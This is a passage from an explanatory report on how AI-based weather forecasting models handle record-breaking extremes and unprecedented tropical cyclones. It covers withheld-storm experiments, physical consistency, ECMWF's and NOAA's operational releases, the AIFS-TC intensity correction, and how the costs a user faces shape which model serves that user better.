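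The two tests don't refute the observation that single forecasts from models trained on squared error are too mild when records fall. A forecaster who compares such a forecast directly with the threshold for a red warning will miss records, whether the cause is a failure to extrapolate or correct averaging. The wind errors also remain a concern, because Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, the learned ensembles had mixed results on extreme wind in the other test, and HRES kept its advantage on the intensity of observed wind records. ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022, so both tests used an outdated version for comparison.

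It is still unclear whether learned models can extrapolate. A local record may resemble weather that the model has learned from elsewhere, as researchers have suggested for unprecedented rain in Dubai. But storms stronger than any in the training data are a harder test. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the team behind the April test is now examining probabilistic models and suspects that they have similar limitations.

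### Records within the wider evidence

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers in November 2026. It found good agreement that learned models mostly do better than physics-based models on temperature extremes, tropical cyclone tracks and the location of large weather systems. The evidence on extreme rain was mixed, and physics-based models tended to do better on event intensity.

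Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still outperform learned models on record-breaking events. Only a handful of the 73 papers they reviewed address such events explicitly, and the April test is the only systematic global evaluation among them. Their conclusion is a fair account of the journal literature at that date, but their search excluded preprints, so the formal review does not cover the October replies or the work of Biegert and colleagues. They do acknowledge contrasting results in unpublished work.

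The case studies in the review fit the idea that learned models predict the location and timing of extreme weather better than its magnitude. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across it. In northern China's exceptional heatwave of June 2023, a learned ensemble gave better probability forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble, although both ensemble means were too cool in the north-east.

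For a user who has to act on a single forecast, whether too few or too many alarms is worse depends on the costs. Messori and colleagues describe a study that applied the cost–loss rule to extreme temperature and wind forecasts from HRES and from ECMWF's learned model, AIFS. HRES detected more of the extremes and was worth more to users whose protection was cheap compared with the loss. AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection was expensive, although the result also varied with place and kind of weather. The port with the 10% threshold would therefore tend to gain more from HRES, and the port with the 50% threshold more from AIFS.

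## Storms removed from the training data

Researchers can test how a learned model handles unprecedented storms without waiting for one to occur. They remove all strong storms from its training data, then use it to forecast a strong storm from the archive, whose true course is known. Comparing its forecast with that of a second model trained on data that includes strong storms shows how much the missing examples matter. This tests extrapolation more directly than record-breaking weather does, because the researchers control each model's training data.

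### Twenty-five versions of one model

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment on FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes little enough compute to train many times. A "gray swan" here is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example. The gray swans in this study were Category 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest class of hurricanes and typhoons.

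They measured a cyclone's strength by its central pressure in ERA5, which is lower for stronger storms. FourCastNet learns from snapshots of the whole global atmosphere, so removing a storm means removing the rest of the world's weather at that moment too. The researchers took out every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which corresponds roughly to a cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. To check that a smaller training set was not itself the problem, they made a control set of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones. There were five training sets:

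| Version | Snapshots removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| Rand (the control) | A random quarter, none with a strong cyclone |
| noTC | All with a strong cyclone anywhere in the tropics |
| noWP | Those with a strong cyclone in the western Pacific |
| noNA | Those with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic |

Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random settings, which gave 25 models. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, and ran each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

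Hurricane Lee, in September 2023, was a typical case. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from Full and Rand predicted that the storm's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every noTC forecast showed the storm weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on noTC would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane, and nothing in the forecast would have suggested that it was wrong.

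The other storms followed the same pattern. In forecasts started a day before a cyclone passed 988 hPa, noTC had some skill on the first day, but the strengthening slowed sharply near that limit and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. In forecasts started a day after the storm had passed the limit, noTC weakened it, seemingly towards the intensities in its training data. A few noTC forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the model had become unstable and was about to break down.

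Two problems with the record-breaking tests also occur here, but they can't explain the difference between Rand and noTC. Sun and colleagues chose their storms by outcome, and FourCastNet gives single forecasts that tend to be too mild. Both problems affect Rand as much as noTC.

A weather service that tested noTC for several years without strong storms would have had no reason to doubt it. Sun and colleagues found that Full, Rand and noTC had similar scores for global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and that noTC was about as good as Full at predicting the tracks of the strongest storms.

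The experiment covers one older model and one kind of storm, and the jump from Category 2 to Category 5 is large. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but did not test this. Messori and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar outcome on a much simpler chaotic system of three equations. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of its states, but performed very poorly on any part left out of the training data.

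A more recent experiment had a different outcome. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested StormGen, a model that generates the rainfall of whole storms. The researchers removed from the training data the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then used StormGen to generate 32 versions of each. Many of the generated storms lay in the range that the training data no longer covered. However, the researchers gave StormGen each storm's initial rainfall and instructed it to produce an extreme storm. FourCastNet had to predict the extreme storm from the state of the atmosphere, as a warning requires. The result shows that a learned model can produce values beyond its training data, but StormGen may be more useful for estimating flood risk than for forecasting a particular flood.

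### Strong storms from another ocean

The two remaining versions of FourCastNet, noWP and noNA, did much better. Each was tested on cyclones in the ocean whose strong storms were missing from its training data. Both forecast strengthening in every case, and the pressure in many of their storms fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific cyclones, noWP did about as well as Full. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can apply what it learns in one ocean to another, even though its inputs implicitly contain information about location.

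Neither noWP nor noNA matched Full overall. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because both were trained on fewer strong cyclones. That is plausible for noWP, since western Pacific storms accounted for about half of the snapshots removed from noTC. It is less convincing for noNA, because North Atlantic storms accounted for only about 9%, so something specific to Atlantic storms may also matter.

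The noTC training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from mid-latitude winter storms, but these did not help because they came from the wrong kind of storm. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their very low pressures often occur with light winds. The model therefore could not learn from them how wind and pressure change together in a Category 5 cyclone.

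### Dubai, April 2024

Transfer between regions may explain a forecast that would otherwise look like extrapolation. On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, and that the wettest station received 259.5 mm, reportedly a national record for 24 hours.

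Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, compared learned forecasts with ERA5, in which rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there in the years used for training was 33 mm. These are the peaks that two of the models forecast:

| Model | Days ahead | Peak 12-hour rainfall (mm) |
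|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 8 | about 41 |
| GraphCast | 5 | 55 |
| FuXi | 5 | about 25 |
| FuXi | 1 | 44 |

ECMWF's AIFS also predicted the storm well up to eight days ahead. ECMWF found that its physics-based model had predicted the event fairly accurately too, so the result does not show that AIFS outperformed physics-based forecasting.

Sun and colleagues consider two explanations for GraphCast's success. It might have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or it might have learned from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere, which they call "translocation". The Dubai rain came from a mid-latitude type of low-pressure system, and the training data for the Northern Hemisphere between 20° and 50° contained many similar systems with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The wind and the humidity each had precedents in Dubai, but their combination carried more moisture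 northwards than in any earlier case there. That combination did have precedents elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues also traced which parts of the input map affected GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai six hours ahead. Most of the influence was local, but some came from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This is weak evidence for transfer, as they acknowledge. A model that uses the same weights for every region can apply what it learned from Florida to Dubai without using data from Florida as input to the forecast.

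### Testing the transfer explanation

A better test changes what the model has learned about other regions. Sun and colleagues took data from 2008 to 2017, capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours for all similar storms outside the Dubai area, and left Dubai's data unchanged. After they briefly retrained GraphCast on this data, its forecast fell from near 55 mm to just above 30 mm. If GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms, the forecast should have barely changed, which would have counted strongly against transfer. The model still predicted the wind and pressure pattern correctly, and its global scores hardly changed.

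This is good evidence that GraphCast uses what it learned about rainfall in other regions to forecast rain in Dubai. It's weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered data not only withheld strong examples but also falsely showed that storms of this kind never produce more than 30 mm. A model able to extrapolate would have learned that limit too. A cleaner test, like the cyclone experiment, would be to remove the strong storms completely, train a model from scratch and compare it with a control. If that model still forecast 55 mm, transfer from other regions would not explain the forecast. Sun and colleagues considered this test too expensive to do with GraphCast.

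Having similar storms from other regions in the training data also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The researchers took the five heaviest rainfalls from such storms in 2020–2023, all of about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included even wetter ones, but five days ahead it predicted only 30 to 60 mm. Part of the shortfall is expected because the researchers picked the five most extreme outcomes, and part comes from smoothing. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai support the smoothing explanation, because they had far more rain one day ahead than five days ahead, even though the storm was equally rare in the training data for both.

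Whether an event is new to a global model therefore depends on weather worldwide. Models such as FourCastNet also scale each input by its global average and spread, so a value that is extreme for Dubai may be ordinary to the model. Good forecasts of local heat records may likewise show transfer from other regions more than extrapolation beyond the training data. Events with no precedent anywhere would include a tropical cyclone stronger than any in the training data, or a mid-latitude storm with well over 126 mm of rain in 12 hours.

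Hakim and Agrawal (2026) constructed such a case in *Gray Swan Factory*, starting from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that lets a computer calculate how each change in the starting state alters the outcome, and searched for small changes that would send the storm towards the US East Coast. The resulting storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They found similar storms for four other Atlantic hurricanes. A weather service would need to check with a physics-based model that these storms are realistic before using them to test a learned model.

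### Physical behaviour

Another way to judge a model is to ask whether its forecasts respect known physics, which doesn't require a rare event. Away from the surface, the winds around a tropical cyclone roughly satisfy a balance of forces:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here V is the wind speed around the storm, r the distance from its centre, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number for the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, so the left side is the slope of that surface. At 20° latitude, a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre requires a slope of about 5.4 m per kilometre. A wind of 25 m/s at the same distance requires only 1.4 m per kilometre. A forecast with a steep slope and weak winds is therefore physically inconsistent.

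Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet violated this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre. Full violated it about as badly as noTC but predicted Category 5 storms far better, so the lack of balance does not explain why noTC failed. Forcing a model to satisfy the balance therefore might not help it predict unprecedented storms. Messori and colleagues report a similar fault in Bris, a regional learned model, which violated important balances in the windstorm Poly and missed the strongest winds near the storm's centre.

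Newer ensembles have improved on part of this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and Google's FGN on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than they did globally. They also reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure in the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts, once the researchers had allowed for differences in the overall distributions of the two variables. This is a different test from the force balance above. The intensities remained close to those in ERA5, which understates the strongest cyclones. The study withheld no storms from training, so it doesn't show whether a newer ensemble would pass the test that noTC failed.

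Tests with imposed disturbances have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues cite work by Hakim and Masanam, who added localised disturbances unlike anything in the training data and found that learned models could predict the atmosphere's response. These disturbances were unusual but not extreme. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested larger changes. For the 2017 storm that brought extreme rain to California's Oroville Dam, it altered the starting conditions to represent a warmer climate and compared learned models with a physics-based model. Two early learned models, one of them with the same design as FourCastNet, lost almost all of the imposed change within 24 hours. This resembles the way noTC pulled strong cyclones back towards values typical of its training data.

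A subtler test concerns tiny errors in the starting state. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster because they begin in small, fast processes and then spread to larger ones. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If errors of every size instead doubled each day, every thousandfold reduction in the initial error would extend the forecast by about ten days, and there would be no limit.

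*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that learned models behave much like this second case. In a physics-based model, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the learned models the growth rate did not depend on the size of the error. Earlier work found the same problem in the newer designs GenCast, Aurora and NeuralGCM, which combines learned and physics-based parts. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites a further study suggesting that differences between GenCast forecasts grow too slowly at very large and very small scales.

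Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the cause to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They trained 12 identical networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast those variables well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the data had error growth close to the real system's, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps has more realistic error growth but gives useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Part of this difference in range may arise because the one-hour version reuses its own output 24 times as often.

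The main concern for early warning is that small differences between an ensemble's starting states may grow too slowly, which would leave the ensemble with too little spread and make its probabilities overconfident. Learned ensembles can create spread in other ways, and WeatherNext 2 gave nearly the right number of heat records in 2022 despite the general problem. A missing butterfly effect is therefore a reason to check calibration at each lead time rather than to reject the model.

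### Bad and altered input

All of these tests assume that the starting data are sound. In a live system, instruments fail, data arrive late, and someone could tamper with the data. Sun and colleagues had to add random noise to FourCastNet's inputs during training to keep its forecasts stable. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) examines random errors in the starting data for one hurricane, and finds little earlier work on how imperfect input affects the hurricane tracks that machine-learning models forecast.

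Random errors are a mild test because most of them cancel out. If a forecast depends on n input values and responds roughly in proportion to small changes in them, the most damaging pattern of changes typically has about √n times the effect of a random pattern of the same total size. A single variable on GraphCast's grid has about a million values, so the factor could be around a thousand. For example, small, carefully chosen changes gave Hakim and Agrawal's altered Fiona a completely different track. Security researchers have also found that deliberately altering observations, by amounts small enough to pass for ordinary measurement error, can make a learned model forecast an extreme event that is not coming.

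Physics-based models are also sensitive in this way, because the atmosphere itself is. Learned models make it easier to search for a damaging pattern, since they run quickly and are built to calculate how outputs depend on inputs. An attacker would also have to get the false data through quality control and data assimilation, which compare each observation with its neighbours and with a recent forecast. Models that forecast directly from observations would need their own version of that check.

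Checking each value against its usual range would miss small coordinated changes. It would also have missed what was new about the Dubai storm, where only the combination of wind and humidity was unprecedented. A weather service could instead start the learned model from each of two centres' analyses, or repeat an alarming forecast without the data from one satellite, and investigate if the storm disappears from the forecast. It could also compare the first six hours of each forecast with new observations. For Hurricane Lee, this would have shown early that noTC was wrong, because it forecast weakening while the storm was rapidly gaining strength.

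## ECMWF and NOAA: admitting learned models into operations

ECMWF and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent of the National Weather Service, both made learned global models operational in 2025. Neither launch announcement gives a score the model had to reach. ECMWF (2025) explains that "operational" means the forecasts are openly available and users get support at any hour. The evidence for relying on these models therefore has to come from the trials, the published comparisons and the models' behaviour after release.

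### ECMWF's trial and release

ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts, so forecasters could watch it for 16 months before it became operational on 25 February 2025. Dueben and colleagues say weather models usually take about a year to move from research to operations. The first operational version, AIFS Single, produces one forecast at a time on a grid of about 28 km.

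*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) compares AIFS with the physics-based model over all of 2023. The paper lists training data only up to 2022, so the test year was new to the model. For large-scale weather patterns over the Northern Hemisphere several days ahead, an AIFS forecast was about as accurate as a physics-based one started 12 to 24 hours later. AIFS was also better at forecasting rainfall of 1 to 10 mm. Above 10 mm, it forecast too few events and scored worse than the physics-based model on the measure Peirce had proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts. Similarly, AIFS forecast partly cloudy skies too often, as models trained on squared error tend to do, when real skies are mostly clear or overcast.

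ECMWF partly chose how smooth AIFS forecasts are. In the last stage of training, the model forecasts up to 72 hours ahead from its own predictions, which adds to the smoothing. Moldovan and colleagues note that more intensive training at this stage can raise headline scores considerably. They chose what they call a subjective compromise between scores and realism, so ECMWF deliberately gave up some accuracy on the usual measures.

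They also showed forecasters individual cases, because they believed good averages were not enough to build trust. In January 2025, snow fell on the US Gulf Coast in amounts expected there about once in a century, and AIFS predicted it ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model. In *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan say such cases give confidence that the model has learned some atmospheric physics. The Dubai flood suggests a more modest reading, since a snowstorm new to Louisiana may resemble many from further north. The article also acknowledges that AIFS Single still struggles with small-scale extremes.

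The AIFS ensemble followed in July, and both versions ran beside the physics-based system, which ECMWF still called "indispensable" for fine detail and for links between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the learned models' errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of their physics-based counterparts. The learned models predicted cyclone positions substantially better but intensities generally worse. A committee of ECMWF's member states welcomed the results and remarked that the learned forecasts were "less jumpy" from one run to the next. Forecasters like this steadiness, but some of it may come from the same smoothing that weakens storms in the forecasts, since averaged forecasts change less between runs.

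### False rain after an upgrade

A few months after AIFS Single became operational, it began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF's staff called the fault "rain pox". Pinnington traces it to a new version of the physics-based system, which changed the soil moisture in the starting data. Wet soil and rain occur together in the training data, mostly because rain wets the soil. AIFS had also learned to predict rain from soil moisture, so it forecast rain in response to the altered data.

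ECMWF corrected the starting data and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture, which encourages the model to learn that rain causes wet soil. The repaired version went live on 27 August 2025 and also scored slightly better.

The long public trial could hardly have exposed this fault, because ECMWF's model had not used soil moisture until the version that became operational in February, when ECMWF added it partly for drought forecasting. The comparison for 2023 could not have exposed the fault either, because the starting data for that year came from older versions of the physics-based system. A global average might also miss a few false showers. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, give unexpected rain over deserts as an example of a fault that skilled people usually find by looking at maps.

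The episode also shows that a learned model started from a physics-based system's analysis can fail when that system improves, so the learned model needs testing again whenever the physics-based system is upgraded. ECMWF ran such a test for its May 2026 upgrade of both. It published the second AIFS ensemble version's scores for January to March 2026, using starting data from both the outgoing and the incoming physics-based system. Moldovan and colleagues also recommend regular retraining on recent analyses, which helps a model adapt but produces a new version that also needs testing.

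### NOAA's three models

NOAA started demonstration runs of its learned models in May 2025, seven months before launch. Its developers took Google DeepMind's GraphCast and trained it further on NOAA's own analyses, because those are what the model starts from in daily use. NOAA (2025) announced three operational models in December and listed weaknesses beside the gains:

| Model | Forecasts per run | Stated gain | Stated weakness |
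|---|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | 1 | Better large-scale weather and cyclone tracks, for 0.3% of the computing | Worse cyclone intensity than the physics-based model |
| AIGEFS | 31 | Skill comparable with the physics-based ensemble, for 9% of the computing | Range of outcomes needs improvement |
| HGEFS | 62 (31 learned, 31 physics-based) | Better than either ensemble alone on most measures | Hurricane intensity needs improvement |

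The announcement is slightly inconsistent about AIGEFS. In one passage, the system extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, but in another its skill is only comparable with that of the existing ensemble. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) also describe its skill as comparable in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. Their summary dates from October, so NOAA knew about the intensity problem before launch.

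The third model, the hybrid, cannot exist without the physics-based ensemble, which makes NOAA's commitment to keep that ensemble running more than a precaution. Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes. If the averages of the two ensembles have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of their combined average has variance

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

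With a correlation of 0.6, the typical error falls by about 11%. Combining the ensembles reduces only errors that scatter in both directions. If one ensemble makes a hurricane's winds 30 knots too weak on average and the other makes them 10 knots too weak, the combination is 20 knots too weak, which is worse than the better ensemble alone. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they tested the hybrid, which improved hurricane tracks appreciably but forecast intensity less accurately than the physics-based ensemble.

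NOAA revised AIGFS on 27 July 2026. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) describes a new error measure for training, part of which uses wind speed and direction instead of separate east–west and north–south components. Suppose a hurricane will pass just north or just south of a port, so that the wind there will be 40 m/s from either the west or the east. A model trained on the separate components minimizes squared error by forecasting the average of the two, which is no wind. Averaging the speeds instead gives 40 m/s.

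According to the notice, the changes improve forecasts of cyclone intensity and rain and reduce blurring, but it gives no figures. NOAA's *Change Log* describes the hurricane intensity forecasts as now comparable with those of the physics-based model, but attributes this improvement to version 1.0. That attribution contradicts the launch announcement, and the improvement fits version 1.1 better. In the first months, outsiders had little official evidence with which to check such statements. NOAA added pages for the three models to its public verification site on 17 June 2026, half a year after launch (National Weather Service, *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*, 2026).

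### Good tracks and weak winds

Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, compared AIFS Single's forecasts for 70 storms in the 2025 cyclone season with the best later estimates of their strongest sustained winds. Over lead times from 12 hours to seven days, the average error was 28.9 knots (54 km/h) and the average bias was −28.8 knots. The two figures are almost equal in size, which means that nearly every forecast was too weak.

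Rapid intensification, an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, leaves people the least time to prepare. For storms that intensified this quickly, the error was 71.1 knots (132 km/h), and the bias was again just as large. In forecasts for Typhoon Fung-Wong, Typhoon Ragasa and Hurricane Melissa, the raw AIFS winds stayed below hurricane force throughout. Ragasa and Melissa reached Category 5, and the raw winds would have given forecasters almost no indication of that strength.

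Allen and colleagues give two reasons why learned models underestimate cyclone winds. The grid is too coarse for the inner core, where the strongest winds blow, and training on squared error blurs even the detail that the grid can represent. Suppose 60 m/s winds will hit one of four neighbouring grid points, each equally likely, while the other three have 15 m/s winds. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 26 m/s at all four points, which is below hurricane force. The blurred storm is still centred on the average of its possible positions, which is a good track forecast. This helps explain why a model can forecast tracks very well even when its wind forecasts are very poor.

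ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* examines the 72-hour stage of training as a further contributor, and also links the smoothing that helps the tracks to underestimated extremes. If so, removing the blur from the model itself might reduce its track accuracy, a trade-off that a separate correction avoids.

### A correction for cyclone intensity

ECMWF and the University of Cambridge presented such a correction, AIFS-TC, on 3 August 2026. It leaves AIFS unchanged and works in a few steps:

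1. A tracking program finds the storm in the AIFS forecast and reads off its position, wind and pressure.
2. The system cuts out the forecast wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-surface heights around the storm, and calculates 112 summary quantities. It also takes in forecasters' real-time record of the storm.
3. Two kinds of learned model estimate how wrong AIFS is. One consists of decision trees that use the summary quantities. The other is a neural network that also reads the cut-out maps.
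4. The system averages the two estimates, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and adds the result to the AIFS intensity.

The developers fitted the system to storms from 2016 to 2024, gave double weight to cases of rapid intensification, and held out storms from 2025 for testing. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours, directed by one scientist who specified the goal and scoring method and checked the results. The agent's first solution was complicated, and a simpler one did just as well.

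These are the average wind errors in knots for 2025, beside those of FNV3, Google DeepMind's cyclone model, and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center:

| Cases | AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All oceans | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| North Atlantic and East Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification, same two oceans | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

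The differences among the last three columns are not statistically significant. For rapid intensification, the 95% interval for AIFS-TC's error runs from about 15 to 29 knots, and the blog post *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives the error as about 23 knots rather than 20.9. The improvement over raw AIFS is far larger than any of these uncertainties.

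The comparison is slightly unfair to the human forecasters, who issue their forecasts before AIFS-TC and FNV3 are available. Allen and colleagues retrained their system with a 12-hour delay and found no significant change. The main test also used storm data that analysts had revised after the event. When Allen and colleagues replaced it with the data forecasters had at the time, the error rose by at most 0.3 knots.

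After correction, forecasts of rapid intensification were still 19.5 knots too weak on average, and the official forecasts were equally low. This average includes only storms that did intensify rapidly, so it doesn't account for false alarms. The global bias fell to −1.9 knots, but the bias was −9.7 knots in the Southern Hemisphere, and the corrected winds were slightly too strong in the western Pacific. A service in Madagascar or Australia that relied only on the global figure would therefore underestimate the remaining error in its region.

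AIFS-TC does not yet cover the AIFS ensemble because its developers trained it, for simplicity, on AIFS Single. Maier-Gerber and colleagues show a prototype applied to both for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, but describe training and applying it to the ensemble as future work. The ensemble was trained with a different error measure that penalises too little spread, so its errors may differ from those of AIFS Single. A correction fitted to average errors could also centre the ensemble correctly but still give the wrong probability of a Category 5 storm, which a decision to evacuate would depend on.

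As of August 2026, the correction was not yet running in real time, even for AIFS Single. ECMWF planned to build a live version, stress-test it and evaluate it with cyclone specialists in its member states, such as those at Météo-France. The back-test is good evidence that the method works, but it included no late or missing data, and the rain pox showed that an unannounced change in input can degrade a learned model's forecasts.

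### Released for some uses

In 2025, AIFS and AIGFS were good enough to guide forecasts of a cyclone's track but not its winds. If ECMWF had withheld AIFS until it got cyclone winds right, forecasters would have gone without its better track forecasts for more than a year. Releasing it alongside the physics-based model was reasonable, provided that users knew which model to use for which forecasts.

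When a model is released only for some uses, that restriction exists mainly in documents. Anyone who downloads AIFS data gets the winds along with everything else. ECMWF's director of forecasts describes the two systems as complementary and leaves users to "decide what best suits their needs", and ECMWF maintains guidance on known issues. An experienced cyclone forecaster will read that guidance or already know what is in it, but it has no effect on a program that automatically uses the winds to calculate storm surge or power cuts. AIFS-TC would not help there either, because it supplies corrected values for a storm's maximum wind and minimum pressure but does not change the wind maps.

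Mixing learned and physics-based models makes the learned models' limits harder to see. Suppose that 20 of the 31 physics-based members in NOAA's hybrid forecast hurricane-force winds at a port and none of the 31 learned members do. The physics-based ensemble gives a probability of 65%, and the hybrid gives 20 out of 62, or 32%. A port that secures its cranes when the probability reaches 50% would do so if it used the physics-based ensemble but not if it used the hybrid. The hybrid may therefore be the wrong ensemble for this decision even if it is the best one for temperature.

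A stricter release could withhold the unreliable output, flag it in the data file, or replace it with a corrected value. Flagging seems the least a centre should do when it knows that one output is biased by tens of knots. Withholding the winds altogether would be harder to justify, because the same model forecasts everyday winds better than the physics-based one, and users in the energy sector want those forecasts.

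### The user's costs

Where both models are usable, the better one depends on the user's costs. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026), a World Bank working paper, compared the physics-based HRES with AIFS for cities exposed to weather hazards. In some cities in southern Europe, HRES was worth more when protection was cheap relative to the loss, and AIFS was worth more when it was expensive, the same split already described for extreme temperature and wind.

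An invented example shows how this comes about. Over a period with ten damaging storms, model A gives 21 warnings, of which 9 are hits, and model B gives 9 warnings, of which 6 are hits. With protection costing C and preventing a loss of L, a user who follows A pays 21C + L, and one who follows B pays 9C + 4L. A is cheaper when 12C < 3L, that is, when

C / L < 1/4.

The port with a ratio of 10% should follow model A, and its neighbour with a ratio of 50% should follow model B. Neither model is better in general, and no score that gives misses and false alarms fixed weights could identify the right model for both ports.

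Olivetti and colleagues extend this rule with penalties for losses that compound, as when a second storm arrives before people have repaired the damage from the first, and for trust that declines after repeated false alarms. These assumptions can reverse the result. If A's 12 false alarms lead the port's crew to ignore one warning in three, they act on 14 warnings, 6 of them hits. Following A then costs 14C + 4L, which is more than B costs, whatever the price of protection. Compounding losses have the opposite effect, since they make each miss more expensive. Olivetti and colleagues found that such assumptions often changed the conclusions drawn from forecast accuracy alone.

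A weather service therefore can't use accuracy scores to choose one model for all its users. It can't use economic value either unless it knows the users' costs and how they respond to false alarms. It can keep both models available and correct their forecasts statistically before comparing them.

### Two attempts at a common test

ECMWF and NOAA each chose the years, measures and reference data for their own comparisons. In October 2025, more than 200 specialists met at a workshop hosted by Environment and Climate Change Canada to discuss how to evaluate learned models before they enter operational use. Their main concern, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), was that developers now train models on scores once used only to verify finished forecasts, which shapes how the models behave. Training on some scores makes forecasts too smooth,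 and training on others makes them predict too much rain.

After the workshop, an existing project for comparing weather models drew up a plan to test learned and physics-based models on one shared global dataset. The plan covers extremes, tropical cyclones and physical consistency as well as basic scores, and pays special attention to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect. It also aims to keep training data out of the test. The results are meant to support future WMO verification standards, so for now this is a research programme that no weather service has to follow.

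Extreme Weather Bench is a test that developers can already run. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, collected cases from 2020 to 2024 and published them with the code for scoring. They used observations where they could, which avoids much of the dispute over whose analysis counts as the truth:

| Hazard | Compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves and severe freezes | Weather stations | How early the model predicts the event; errors in the highest and lowest temperatures |
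| Outbreaks of severe thunderstorms | Storm reports from the United States, Canada and Australia | How early the model predicts the outbreak; overlap of forecast and actual areas; false alarms |
| Tropical cyclones (98 storms) | Best later estimates of track and strength | Place, time, wind and pressure at landfall |
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring floods) | ERA5 | How early the model predicts landfall; position and overlap on land |

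The measures are based on what people need to know. The heatwave test, for example, includes the warmest night, because people die when their homes do not cool down.

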